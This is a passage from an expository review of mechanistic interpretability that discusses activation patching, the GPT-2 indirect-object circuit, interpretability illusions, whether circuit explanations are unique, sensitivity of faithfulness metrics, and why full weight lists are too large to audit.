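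They also tested an explanation of induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text and now sees "A" again predicts "B". The simple version of the explanation kept 35% of a two-layer model's performance. A revised version, which let information flow by several additional routes, kept 86%. The revision probably brought the explanation closer to the model, but some of the gain may be automatic, because the software leaves each route that an explanation allows more nearly intact.

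Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of its inventors, later suggested in a comment under the post that this was partly because it is annoying to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad, which he thought they were. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. A reply to his comment mentions explanations of small arithmetic networks that held up quite well.

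### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a complete behaviour of a language model in more detail than any earlier attempt they knew of. They studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher score (logit) than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher.

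GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of them do most of the work, by an algorithm with three steps:

1. "Duplicate token" heads notice that "John" has appeared before and pass on the position of its first appearance.
2. "S-inhibition" heads use this signal to stop later heads from attending to "John".
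3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Other heads in the circuit support these steps, and two work against them by lowering the score of the right name.

Wang and colleagues found the name mover heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect only along chosen routes. They took the substitute activations from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. Three heads with a large direct effect on the right answer attended mainly to the indirect object. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues used the weights to calculate what each would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average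 head. The intervention, the attention pattern and the weights therefore all supported the claim about name movers.

The circuit as a whole had to pass three tests. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference. K is a set of the circuit's components, and C∖K is the circuit without K. To run C alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences, after finding that zeroing gave noisy results.

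- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit performs as well as the model.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every choice of K, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to damage.
- Minimality: for each component v there should be some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so that every component contributes under some condition.

The circuit scored 0.46 on faithfulness, meaning it kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Each component changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original, which is a low bar for minimality. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later applied statistical tests to published circuits and reported that two of them approximated the model about as well with 20% of their connections removed.

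Completeness was the hardest test. Wang and colleagues could not try every set K of components, because the number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. When K was a random set or a whole class of heads, the damaged circuit and the damaged model differed little. But when they built K one component at a time to maximize the difference, it reached 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The circuit therefore leaves out something the model can use.

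Faithfulness alone does not show that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit, which left out several of the full circuit's 26 heads, scored 0.1 on faithfulness, closer to the model than the full circuit, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. A 2026 re-analysis of the task returned to the separate question of whether quite different circuits would also pass these tests.

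The account also led to a prediction that anyone can check from the model's outputs alone. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence mentioning Mary again, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. The result supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, but is much weaker evidence about which heads are responsible. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to Mary's second appearance, which their account doesn't cover.

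### Components that take over

Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. By their account these heads write the answer, so performance should have collapsed, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to copy the name. They called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, while the rest behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup behavior comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them, but they did not test this.

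Backup components make a negative result hard to interpret. The name movers do most of the copying in the intact model, but someone who removed them and looked only at the output might conclude that they do almost nothing. If ablating a part has no effect, the network can manage without that part but may still use it when it is present.

An explanation can also look better than it should because it leaves something out. Redwood Research gives the example of heads that suppress a rule of thumb, like the two that lower the right name's score in the indirect-object task. On inputs where the rule of thumb is correct, these heads only reduce performance. If a hypothesis omits them, the test can disrupt them, which raises performance and may hide the fact that the hypothesis also omits a part the model needs.

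### Twelve neurons and the Lion King

Researchers often demonstrate interpretability by removing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. In a 2026 essay, the interpretability company Goodfire described a riddle about *The Lion King* that the language model Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. When it instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability stayed at 0.91.

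*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much such a demonstration can establish. This single-author preprint used open models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and did not test Goodfire's neurons. Its strength is that Yavuz measured the effect of every subset of a group of 12 neurons, all 2¹² = 4,096 of them.

The first study tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect. Setting them to zero reduced the margin between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no measurable effect. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the group, and the pattern held when Yavuz reworded the questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same group reduced the margin by 24%. By the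 usual standards, these neurons looked like part of how the model recalls capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin changed by only 0 to 1%, depending on how the other questions were chosen. The replacement had little effect because the activations are almost the same on every question. They typically differed from their own average by 0.12, while their typical size was 2.53. Values that vary so little cannot indicate whether the question is about France or Sweden. Zeroing had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, which is the problem Redwood Research had raised with zero ablation. The comparison with random neurons could not reveal this, because random neurons don't supply that signal either.

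The second study used questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is "Simba" and the final answer is "Scar". Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that a model answered correctly by a sufficient margin. For each, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked only who the main character is. An answer counted as flipped if the model then gave the intermediate answer a higher logit than the final one.

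| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by patching 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answers that began with the intermediate answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flipped the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Fewest neurons that flipped an answer, across questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
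| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

All three models changed their answer from "Scar" to "Simba", and none required intervening on all 12 neurons. For many questions, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the answer. Intervening on these 12 neurons therefore can change the answer, but this does not show that the answer depends on those 12 and no others.

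The number of sufficient subsets seems to depend on how close the model's original decision was. Among questions with an original margin below 4, 13 of 15 had non-overlapping subsets that each flipped the answer, compared with 4 of 13 above that level. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this evidence is only suggestive. The pattern is plausible because a small push can reverse a close decision, and many sets of neurons can supply one.

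Unlike the neurons in the first study, those in the second depend on the content of the question. When Yavuz used one question's 12 neurons on other questions, patching each question with activations from its own first step, the margin typically fell by between 9% and 18%. On the neurons' own question, it fell by more than 150%, enough to reverse it. But activations from an unrelated two-step question also cut the margin, typically by about 85% to 92%, with wide variation. Some of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the route to "Scar" and is unrelated to Simba, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate answer.

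Yavuz's experiments also had practical limits. Yavuz intervened only at the last word of the prompt and drew only one random group per question. The non-overlapping subsets passed a test based only on margins, and Yavuz did not check what text the model would write. Yavuz also chose the 12 neurons largely for their individual effects, so the search could have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

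### States the network never reaches

The algebra on the three-neuron network proved that no input can make y greater than 1, yet setting h₂ to zero at (1, 1) made y equal 2. The intervention left h₁ at 2 and h₂ at 0, which no input can do, because h₂ always equals h₁ − 1 once h₁ is above 1. The same problem can arise when h₂ is set to a value it takes on another input. Copying h₂ from (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) left both neurons at 1, and no input produces that combination.

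These interventions still correctly show that the weights make h₂ lower the output by twice its value. In a larger network, later parts might respond to an impossible combination in ways they never do in normal use, and a researcher could mistake that response for how the network normally works.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a systematic way for this to happen. Many researchers think that networks store information in directions, meaning weighted mixtures of neurons, more often than in single neurons. They therefore patch only the part of an activation that lies along a direction v of length 1. If p_A and p_B are the amounts along v on inputs A and B, patching from A into B gives

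patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) · v.

This can go wrong with only two neurons. Suppose the output equals the second neuron's activation, and the first neuron has no connection to the output. The activations are (2, 0) on input A and (0, 0) on input B, so the output is 0 on both. Patching from A into B along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 replaces B's component along v, which is 0, with A's, which is √2. The patched activation is (0, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1.

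Only the first neuron distinguishes the inputs, and it cannot affect the output. The diagonal direction mixes it with the second neuron, which can. Patching along the diagonal therefore turns a difference in the first neuron into a change in the second. This makes the diagonal appear to carry information about the input that the network uses, although copying both activations from A in full would leave the output at 0. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They call a direction like the first neuron's disconnected and one like the second's dormant.

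The danger is greatest when software searches for the direction whose patch has the desired effect, because the search can find such mixtures by itself. Makelov and colleagues ran such a search on the indirect-object task and found a direction that seemed to record the position of a name. The direction was in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between attention layers, but according to Wang and colleagues, this layer contributes very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in the recall of facts, which may explain why other researchers could edit a fact by changing weights where the model did not appear to store it.

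They do not reject the method. They also found a direction for the same position information in the residual stream, the shared channel through which layers pass their results. They confirmed this direction's role with further experiments that tested how the model uses it, not only how it affects the answer.

Makelov and colleagues discuss another way to read their result. In the two-neuron example, suppose u is the sum of the activations and w is the first minus the second. Both u and w are 2 on input A and 0 on input B, and the output is half of u − w. One could then say that u and w both carry information about the input but normally cancel, and that patching along the diagonal changes u without changing w, so they no longer cancel. The arithmetic is the same under either reading, but Makelov and colleagues think this one is implausible as a general account, because it would imply that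 almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model contains such a cancelling pair.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues disputed the label, arguing that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The two-neuron example suggests why more patching may not end the dispute. Both descriptions give the same output for every possible patch, so preferring one has to rest on something else, such as which directions the rest of the network reads from and writes to.

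### From "it matters" to "it means"

Interventions are best at refuting definite predictions. One counterexample was enough to reject the claim that h₁ only detects whether any input is on, and resampling counted against the idea that Yavuz's first 12 neurons stored facts about particular capitals. A successful intervention supports the claim that changing one part of the network changes the output in a specific way, for the inputs and replacement tested. This is more than LIME or a saliency map can establish about the inside of a network.

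A label such as "detects that both inputs are on" is a stronger claim. When inputs can only be 0 or 1, "both inputs are on" and "the sum is greater than 1" are both true only at (1, 1), so every swap among those inputs gives the same result under either label. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Here, a new input, (2, 0), distinguishes the labels. Only one input is on, but h₂ is 1, so the second label is better. In a language model, the researcher would first have to think of the rival label and then find text where only one of the two labels applies.

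In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested a label in a case with a known cause. Language models received multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an unnamed expert endorsed a wrong option. In the three models of the main analysis, this sentence raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When told to explain their answers, most models hardly ever mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the part of the computation that produced the explanation still used the information about which option the expert had named.

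The most promising evidence was a direction in one model's activations that predicted which option the expert had named with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. In all three repetitions, intervening along this direction changed the model's output more than intervening along a comparable random direction. Many studies would stop at that comparison, but Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the record of which option the expert had named, so that it could contain no information about the expert's choice. The scrambled direction reproduced between 61% and 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on that information.

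The proposed remedy is to subtract the effect of such a control and count only the remainder:

specificity = Δ(intervention on the named variable) − Δ(matched intervention without its identity),

where Δ is the change in the output. Failing this test does not show that the explanation ignored the expert, because the information could have travelled by a route that nobody tested. Eftekharizadeh therefore records a failure as "not established". Passing it doesn't settle the matter either. A fourth model met the criterion on one measure, but the two interventions had altered its activations by different amounts. Changing the named option had also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the effect could have come from the agreement.

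## Do the tests single out one explanation?

More than one explanation may pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it could have produced the data. Interpretability researchers similarly call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests, so whether it is identifiable can depend on which tests are used. A lack of identifiability matters most when two analysts work independently, because they can reach different explanations that both pass the tests without either analyst having made a mistake.

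### Two routes to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either copy alone would be enough to produce it.

A researcher looking for the circuit has four candidates. The usual test of faithfulness keeps the candidate, sets every other part to zero and compares the output with the full network's:

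| Parts kept | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Same as the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |
| A | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Three candidates pass the tests. Researchers often break such ties by choosing the smallest circuit, but here that leaves both A and B, and it excludes the only candidate that describes the whole network. Other general preferences can't choose between A and B either, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged, and any rule that doesn't depend on their names must give them the same rating.

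More interventions do single out one explanation. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the B-only circuit predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Forcing B to 1 refutes the A-only circuit in the same way. The circuit with both parts predicts every result correctly. These are interchange interventions, since forcing A to 1 while X is 0 is the same as copying A's value from a run on X = 1. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to their indirect-object circuit would also work, because removing A from the A-only circuit fixes its output at 0, while removing A from the full network leaves the output unchanged.

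This case is easier than a real one because the researcher already knows that there are two copies. In a large network, a backup may take over only on certain inputs, and finding the interventions that expose it is an unsolved problem. The interventions that distinguish the three circuits also make A and B differ, which no input can do. A critic who rejects evidence from states the network never reaches would therefore have no way to choose among the circuits.

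*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proves that, when some candidate explanation is exactly right, adding tests can only shrink the set of candidates that pass. An analyst therefore cannot make an explanation unique by dropping tests.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often such ties occur in trained networks. Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The three-neuron network computes the same function on inputs of 0 and 1, but theirs is larger, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It is still small enough for a computer to try every circuit.

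They first looked for circuits by running every possible subset of the neurons and connections as a separate network, and kept the 85 that made no errors. They then tried to label every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Working from the inputs towards the output, they chose a threshold that split a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and accepted a label only if the neurons feeding into that one could account for it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

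A neuron can be read as more than one logic gate because its activation can take many values, and the reading depends on the threshold above which it counts as on. In the three-neuron network, h₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four input pairs. With a threshold between 0 and 1 it is an OR gate, and with a threshold between 1 and 2 it is an AND gate. Méloux and colleagues list a real case from another XOR network, in which one neuron is a NAND gate (off only when both inputs are on) if the threshold is −0.003 and a NOR gate (on only when both are off) if it is 0.321.

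Consistency rules out some readings. If h₁ and h₂ were both AND gates, both would be 0 at (0, 0) and at (1, 0), yet the network's output differs between those inputs. That leaves h₁ as OR and h₂ as AND. Even then, the output neuron could compute either "h₁ and not h₂" or "exactly one of h₁ and h₂". These differ only when h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, which never happens in normal use. Forcing the neurons into that state gives −2, which counts as 0 and favours "h₁ and not h₂".

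Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. For the main example they tried only two algorithms, but found 159 ways of matching an algorithm's steps to neurons in which every intervention gave the predicted result, not counting matches contained in a larger one. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the test could not determine which algorithm the network used or where the steps took place.

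Interchange interventions gave a unique answer in the two-route example but not here. Whether they do depends partly on how finely the test compares outputs. In the three-neuron network, the claim that h₁ only detects whether any input is on failed 6 of 16 swaps when the test compared exact numbers. If any output above ½ counts as 1, the same claim passes all 16, because the network's output of 2 and the predicted output of 1 both count as 1.

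### Larger networks and several tasks

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates and found many more explanations for the larger networks. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. They also understate the number of circuit readings, because the search skipped circuits that contained most of the network.

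By contrast, training one network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations up to four gates, with no clear change after that. This is probably because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models also do many things at once, which may limit the number of explanations that fit them, but they have far more spare capacity.

Changing the training did not remove the problem. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers had 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit.

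These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and they count two readings separately even if the readings differ only on a combination of values that never occurs. A human analyst would see many of the 45,543 readings as variants of one account. But some of the ties are between different algorithms, and one such tie is enough to show that a perfect score doesn't always identify the right algorithm.

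### Scores that depend on the method

Nobody can enumerate the circuits in a language model, so researchers search for a good one and report its faithfulness score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores can change a great deal with details of the test that seem unimportant. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

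- how finely to divide the network, for example into attention heads or single neurons;
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along one connection;
- what value to put in its place;
- which word positions to change;
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a run on an altered input;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

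They compared seven earlier studies of language models, and no two had made the same six choices.

In the two-route network, such a choice can reverse the conclusion. If a researcher keeps A and sets B to zero, the output is always right, so A looks like the complete circuit. If the researcher sets A to zero and keeps B, the output is also always right, so A looks irrelevant. Both results are correct, because A is enough to produce the behaviour but not necessary for it.

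The choice between replacing whole outputs and replacing single connections can matter just as much. According to Miller and colleagues, the indirect-object circuit consists of particular connections, but Wang and colleagues scored it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. This leaves connections outside the circuit working. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in their own circuits. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the chosen components than when they kept only the chosen connections.

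The replacement value even affects what task the circuit has to perform. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences that share the same grammar, so a circuit can pass by handling the names while the rest of the network still supplies the grammar. Miller and colleagues conclude that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit. The score still has a definite meaning, and anyone who knows the six choices can reproduce it, but it can't be compared with a score that measures something else.

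The result also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are similar across inputs but also across tasks, largely because they share the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but also between inputs for the same task. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which seeks guarantees of stability, describes how replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit.

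### Would a second analyst file the same claim?

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked what this flexibility would mean for an official document. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Annex IV calls for the system's "general logic" and an assessment of the technical measures that help people interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. The passages Mahale quotes do not mention circuits, so the argument applies only if a provider offers a circuit as evidence. In that case, the filing has value only if a second analyst with the same system and tool would file a compatible one.

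The study used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and varied the method of finding the circuit, the replacement values, the altered sentences, the faithfulness score, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run, so the results could not influence the choice of analysis. The plan contained 18,480 combinations of settings, but one of the seven discovery methods crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 each produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the threshold.

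A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a provider might file, about which layers were most involved and how widely the circuit was spread. Nine different statements occurred. The share of pairs of settings that disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where n is the number of settings that gave a particular statement, the sum runs over the nine statements, and N is 7,561. The result was 73.2%. If all nine statements had been equally common, it would have been about 89%.

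The most common statement accounted for 41.1% of the settings and described a widely spread circuit dominated by early layers. The next accounted for 28.5% and described a small circuit dominated by late layers. Mahale treats these as contradictory and proposes that a claim is fit to file only if the most common statement accounts for at least 1 − α of all defensible settings, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. Even with α at 20%, the statement would have needed 80% of the settings.

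The rule spares a regulator from having to decide which settings are correct. But settings that share an error can agree perfectly. Whoever draws up the list of defensible settings also has some control over the outcome, although Mahale would require a citation for each setting.

### What circuit size does to the result

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. The program gave the same statement for all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections. It must have been the statement that early layers dominate, since no other statement occurred that often, so these circuits account for about 87% of the settings that produced it. The program also gives a single statement for all randomly chosen circuits of that size, because they touch every component. The claim about early layers may therefore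 reflect how the program describes huge circuits more than how the model finds the name.

The smallest circuits have a different problem, which is low accuracy. About a third of the settings gave a circuit with only ten connections. Accuracy was about 51% among the smallest circuits, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve, and 95% among the largest. A careful analyst might reject a circuit that performs so badly, even if the threshold allowed it.

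When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27.5% of pairs disagreed, against 42.3% for random circuits of equal size, so the discovered circuits carry real information about the model. A version of the statement that mentions only the layers gave almost the same figure, 27.1%. These figures measure the problem more fairly than the overall 73.2%, but they still mean that more than a quarter of comparable pairs disagree about where the behaviour takes place. Fixing any one setting would not bring the overall figure close to that. The faithfulness score was the most influential setting, and 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when every analyst used the same one.

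The evidence comes from one author, one model and one task. The failures were also uneven. One of the four scores accounted for more than half of the surviving settings, because almost every circuit passed its threshold. Mahale had registered a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it.

### Different circuits, one computation

Two circuits with few connections in common might still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in five models from the Pythia family of open language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by giving "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers grouped the words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, then searched for circuits separately in each band and in a mixed sample. The search method removes connections one at a time if doing so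 makes little difference. Three searches for each of the five conditions in each model produced 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words were larger, but in most other respects they were interchangeable. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. A core shared by most conditions kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Exchanging activations between frequency bands also gave no sign of separate mechanisms. Repeated searches on the same kind of words produced different circuits too, which suggests that the search creates many of the differences. If the model needs one of two connections, but either will do, the search has to keep one, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps.

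Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that the tests could detect separate mechanisms, since otherwise a negative result like this would mean little. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components in six of the models. The same tests detected the difference. The tests did not cover differences between word positions or between features inside a component, so the circuits could still have differed there.

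Mahale replied to this objection by checking whether the circuits in the GPT-2 study got the same sentences right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of their successes and failures, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this low agreement is unsurprising, since circuits that perform at chance have no reason to agree. Yet kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes at which the circuits were mostly accurate. The two studies don't conflict, because Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method on different words, while Mahale varied the method. An analyst who finds two different circuits therefore can't assume either that they are the same mechanism or that they are different ones.

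Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a definition of sameness. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one of them also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they estimate equivalence from samples, without having to say what the interpretation is:

1. Take two networks and make a variant of each by altering parts that appear to have nothing to do with the task.
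2. Measure how closely each network's activations resemble those of its own variant, and how closely they resemble the other network's.
3. Repeat this n times and let s be the number of times a network was at least as close to its own variant as to the other network.
4. Calculate the score 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round makes two comparisons. If the networks work the same way, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

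Sun and Toneva tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks that used each one. Four procedures sorted the list and two counted its entries. Networks that used the same procedure scored high against one another. Sorting networks scored 0.43 on average against one another and 0.01 against counting networks. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

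The method could save work if an easily studied small model turned out to be equivalent to a large one. It is less useful for choosing between two explanations of the same network, because a high score means that two networks probably share an algorithm but does not identify that algorithm. For the language models, making the variants also required a circuit found in earlier work, so any doubt about that circuit also applies to the score.

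### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that it does not matter if more than one explanation passes the tests. If two explanations predict the same behaviour and allow the same control over it, a user may have no reason to care which is true. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

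The reply holds only where the explanations agree about the result of what the user wants to do. In the two-route network, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B predict the normal output equally well. But if an engineer relies on either circuit and disables the part it contains, the behaviour continues. In other cases the choice doesn't matter. Yavuz found two separate groups of neurons that could each change a model's answer, and either group would work for someone who only wanted to change it.

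A realist may object that the network does implement one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't dispute this, but argues that a realist still needs evidence favouring that algorithm over its rivals. Identifying the "ur-explanation" that Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe every network has would require the same kind of evidence. Preferring simpler explanations helps only to a degree. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether anyone should reject an explanation because it needs one more neuron than a completely different one.

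The most practical proposal is to state in advance which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that which explanation is best then becomes an objective matter, and that if several tie, researchers should report them all. It also recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis flagged brain regions as responding to the people's emotions.

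One of its experiments shows why the comparison is useful. The experiment used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using Google's language model BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This control helps researchers avoid reporting a mechanism that doesn't exist, but it can't help them choose between mechanisms that both exist, as A and B do.

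Méloux and colleagues suggest breaking such ties by requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. This would rule out both of the smaller circuits in the two-route network, because each leaves out the other copy, and that omission can't be justified. But the requirement would be laborious to meet, since an account of GPT-2 small that kept only 200 of its connections would have to justify omitting the other 32,291.

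## Is a complete description of a network too large to audit?

The only complete description of a network is its architecture and the full list of its weights. An analyst can use it to compute any output or activation exactly, as well as the result of any intervention, and two analysts who download the same file have the same description. But nobody can use it as an explanation. A loan applicant who asked why a model turned him down would not learn the reason from a list of a billion weights.

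A person reading one parameter a second without sleep would need about four years to read the 124 million parameters of GPT-2 small, about 5,500 years to read GPT-3's 175 billion, and about 32,000 years to read a trillion. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, puts the size of an advanced model's weights in the terabytes. A trillion parameters fill two terabytes at two bytes each. A computer can process a file that size quickly, so the obstacle is how much a person can take in.

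### Tracing a model and understanding its parts

In his 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished two things people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. The three-neuron network has both properties, since a person can work out y on paper and say what the weight of −2 is for.

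A linear model can be decomposable but too large for a person to work through. Suppose a model rates film reviews by adding up a weight for each word, such as +2 for "superb" and −3 for "dull". Each weight is easy to understand however many there are, so the model stays decomposable. But nobody can work through a sum with 50,000 terms in a reasonable time or keep it in mind. Lipton concluded that a big enough linear model, or a long enough list of rules, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

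A large language model has too many parameters for a person to work through, and nobody can say what most of them mean individually. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find larger parts of the model that make sense on their own.

### Size as the source of opacity

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, considers five properties that people say make networks hard to understand. Networks are large, they use continuous values where older programs used symbols, they are nonlinear, their internal variables have no assigned meaning, and training adjusts them a little at a time on batches of examples in random order. To test each property, Søgaard adds it to a model generally considered readable, such as a small decision tree, and asks whether the model becomes unreadable.

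Networks are hard to follow because of their size, not their nonlinearity. Small decision trees are also nonlinear, and people can follow them. Søgaard gives an example with two steps like those that neurons perform. If x is above 30, f is 3x + 4, and otherwise f is x. If f is above 15, the output is 4f + 3, and otherwise it is x. With a little effort, a reader can work out that the output is x when x is at most 15, 4x + 3 when x is above 15 and at most 30, and 12x + 19 when x is above 30. Longer chains are harder to follow because they have more steps. No one could follow a decision tree with millions of nested conditions, even though each condition is simple.

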